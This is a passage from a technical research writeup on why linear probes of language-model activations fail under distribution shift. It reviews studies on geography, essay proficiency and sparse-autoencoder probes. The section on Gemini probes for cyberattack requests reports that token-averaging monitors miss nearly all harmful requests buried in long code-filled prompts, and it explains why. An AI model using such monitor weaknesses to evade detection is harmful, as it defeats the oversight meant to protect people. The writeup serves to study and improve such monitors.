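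If topic and label are unrelated in deployment, the same probe has an error of 1.30, worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. A probe that ignored the topic could reach 0.5. The GCV estimate for the original probe would still be 0.16. Unlabelled deployment activations would show that the two coordinates are no longer correlated, but the covariate-shift formula would also give 0.16, because it assumes that labels depend on activations as they did in training.

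That answer could be right. The training data and Σ′ would be the same if the labels kept following the training rule and the error stayed at 0.16. Only labels from deployment can distinguish this case from the one where the error is 1.30.

The two kinds of shift are harder to separate when a concept is nonlinear, because the best linear probe can change even when the relation between input and label does not. For example, if the true rule is y = x², the best straight line has slope 2 for inputs near 1 and slope −2 for inputs near −1. If the activations are Gaussian and the labels are yes-or-no and depend on a single direction, a covariate shift changes only the length of the best weight vector, which affects squared error but not AUROC. For other activations, the direction can change as well.

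Barenholtz's ridge probes predicted the coordinates of places with an R² between 0.48 and 0.89 on random splits, depending on the representation. When he held out each continent in turn, R² was negative for every representation, between −0.94 and −0.22 for the language models and averaged word vectors. The probes were therefore less accurate on the held-out continent than if they had predicted the average location of its places every time.

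The formula for a fixed β probably could not predict this result, although a change in Σ could in principle describe the shift, because the location of a place does not depend on which continents are in the training set. The probes on language models had several training places per dimension, so the likelier cause is that the best linear map from activations to coordinates differs between continents. Holding out blocks of death years reduced the performance of these probes less, and their R² stayed positive, at 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.19 for Llama-2-7B.

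### Long contexts and conversations

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set contained short prompts and multi-turn conversations. Each probe's threshold was set using validation prompts, which were also short. The long test prompts contained large amounts of code, and the ordinary ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each probe missed and the share of harmless prompts that it flagged.

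| Probe | Missed, short | Missed, long | Missed, multi-turn | Flagged, ordinary long prompts | Flagged, harmless multi-turn security talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |

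(An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The first two of its rows differ only in the training data.)

The linear probe that averages over tokens misses almost every harmful request in a long prompt. A request of 1,000 tokens inside 900,000 tokens of code contributes only about 1/900 of the average activation. For the request to add as much to the score as it would on its own, the probe's weights would have to be about 900 times as large. The rule that relates averaged activations to labels has therefore changed, and replacing the covariance Σ with Σ′ cannot capture that, even though the covariance of the averages changes too.

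The same kind of linear probe finds 98% of these requests when it uses the highest running average of its scores along the text. The concept direction therefore still carries information in long prompts, but averaging over the whole prompt hides it. Taking the maximum also causes false positives, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. The probe flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and three quarters of the harmless security conversations.

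In the multi-turn data, requests become harmful gradually, and the averaging probe missed 63% of them even though its training set included multi-turn conversations. Part of this shift may be a change in Σ, but error rates alone cannot show how much, because they also depend on the threshold. A probe that still ranked harmful conversations above harmless ones could miss most of the harmful ones if all its scores had fallen.

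Training on long prompts cut the attention probe's miss rate on such prompts from 88% to 1.3%, but training required 22 times as many resources. The miss rate on multi-turn conversations fell only from 36% to 29%.

### Essays from an unseen corpus

In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan fitted five kinds of probe to seven embedding models (language models trained to turn a text into one vector) to predict language learners' proficiency on a five-level scale. They used 6,049 essays in seven languages from nine corpora. They measured agreement between the predicted and true levels by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

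Averaged over all probes, agreement was 0.587 on a random 20% of the essays and 0.379 on a corpus left out of training, a fall of 35%. A baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336. The activations' advantage over this baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

A change in Σ can describe part of this shift, since a new language or essay topic changes which directions vary, but the labelling rule may also change. Some corpora average the scores of three raters, one converts a ranking by 37 judges into levels, and another uses the level of the learner's course. On a random split, a probe can also score higher by identifying the corpus and predicting its typical level. For example, 96% of the essays in the Italian corpus have one of two levels.

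Having few labels per dimension may explain another part of the fall. The linear regression probe used ridge regression with a fixed penalty of 1 on the summed loss. This is equivalent to a λ of about 0.0002, which is almost no penalty unless the activations vary very little. A random 80% of the essays gives about 4,839 labels, so the largest Qwen3 model was close to the peak at p = n. The table compares this probe with logistic regression, averaging agreement over layers.

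| Model | p | p/n | Ridge, random split | Logistic, random split | Ridge, new corpus | Logistic, new corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 0.21 | 0.624 | 0.626 | 0.401 | 0.363 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 0.53 | 0.630 | 0.659 | 0.323 | 0.381 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.85 | 0.531 | 0.683 | 0.248 | 0.372 |

With uncorrelated features and no penalty, the excess risk at these ratios would be 0.27, 1.1 and 5.5 times the label noise. The ridge probe's results follow that order on new corpora, while the logistic probe's results hardly change. In two other models with 4,096 dimensions, ridge also does worse than logistic regression on the random split.

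Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan found that the ridge probe did unusually badly on the 8B model, and that on new corpora its predictions from about layer 25 of the 4B model onward often fell far outside the range of levels. They suggest that the model's representation of proficiency becomes nonlinear there. Noise in the probe's weights is a plausible alternative, because it has a larger effect along directions where activations vary more in a new corpus. The logistic probe, which is also linear, did better. Refitting the ridge probe with a tuned penalty would help decide between the explanations.

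The ranking of models on the random split only roughly predicted their ranking on new corpora. Each model's score here is the average over the five kinds of probe, each at its best layer. Across the seven models, the correlation between scores on the random split and scores on new corpora is about 0.6. E5-Large came fourth on the random split and first on new corpora.

### New languages, names and test sets

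Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) included eight shifted datasets in a larger comparison of probing methods on Gemma-2-9B, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* For each dataset, they trained probes on up to 1,024 ordinary examples and tested them on 300 shifted ones. Three test sets change the language of the text. Three others alter the form of the names or replace historical figures with cartoon characters. The other two are harder versions of standard tests of grammaticality and logical inference.

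The researchers compared logistic regression with probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Logistic regression generally did better on the shifted data, although they had hoped that a small number of interpretable features would transfer better. For two of the datasets, a language model ranked the sparse probe's eight features by relevance, based on their descriptions. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 in one dataset and 0.052 in the other, which suggests that some of the other features had been correlated with the concept in the training data but not in the shifted data.

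Of the eight shifts, the changes of language are closest to pure covariate shift in the text, because a translation normally keeps its label. It is an open question whether the model's activations represent the concept along the same direction in both languages. If they do, Σ′ describes the whole shift in the activations. Replacing real people with cartoon characters may change what the label depends on, and the harder versions of standard tests may combine both kinds of shift.

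Translation could therefore separate the two kinds of shift. One could translate part of Wu and Wei's Truth dataset, which has enough labels to estimate β in the original language, and measure Σ′ on the translations. The formula would then predict the error of ridge probes on the translations, assuming the concept direction stays the same. For well-trained probes, any measured error above the prediction would estimate $d^\top\Sigma' d$, the error caused by the change in direction.

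The covariance-weighted cosine of Ying and colleagues shows, on real activations, that the deployment covariance matters. But the cosine compares pairs of truth probes, and one probe in each pair was trained on labels from the test domain. It therefore explains a transfer failure but does not predict it from the original training data.
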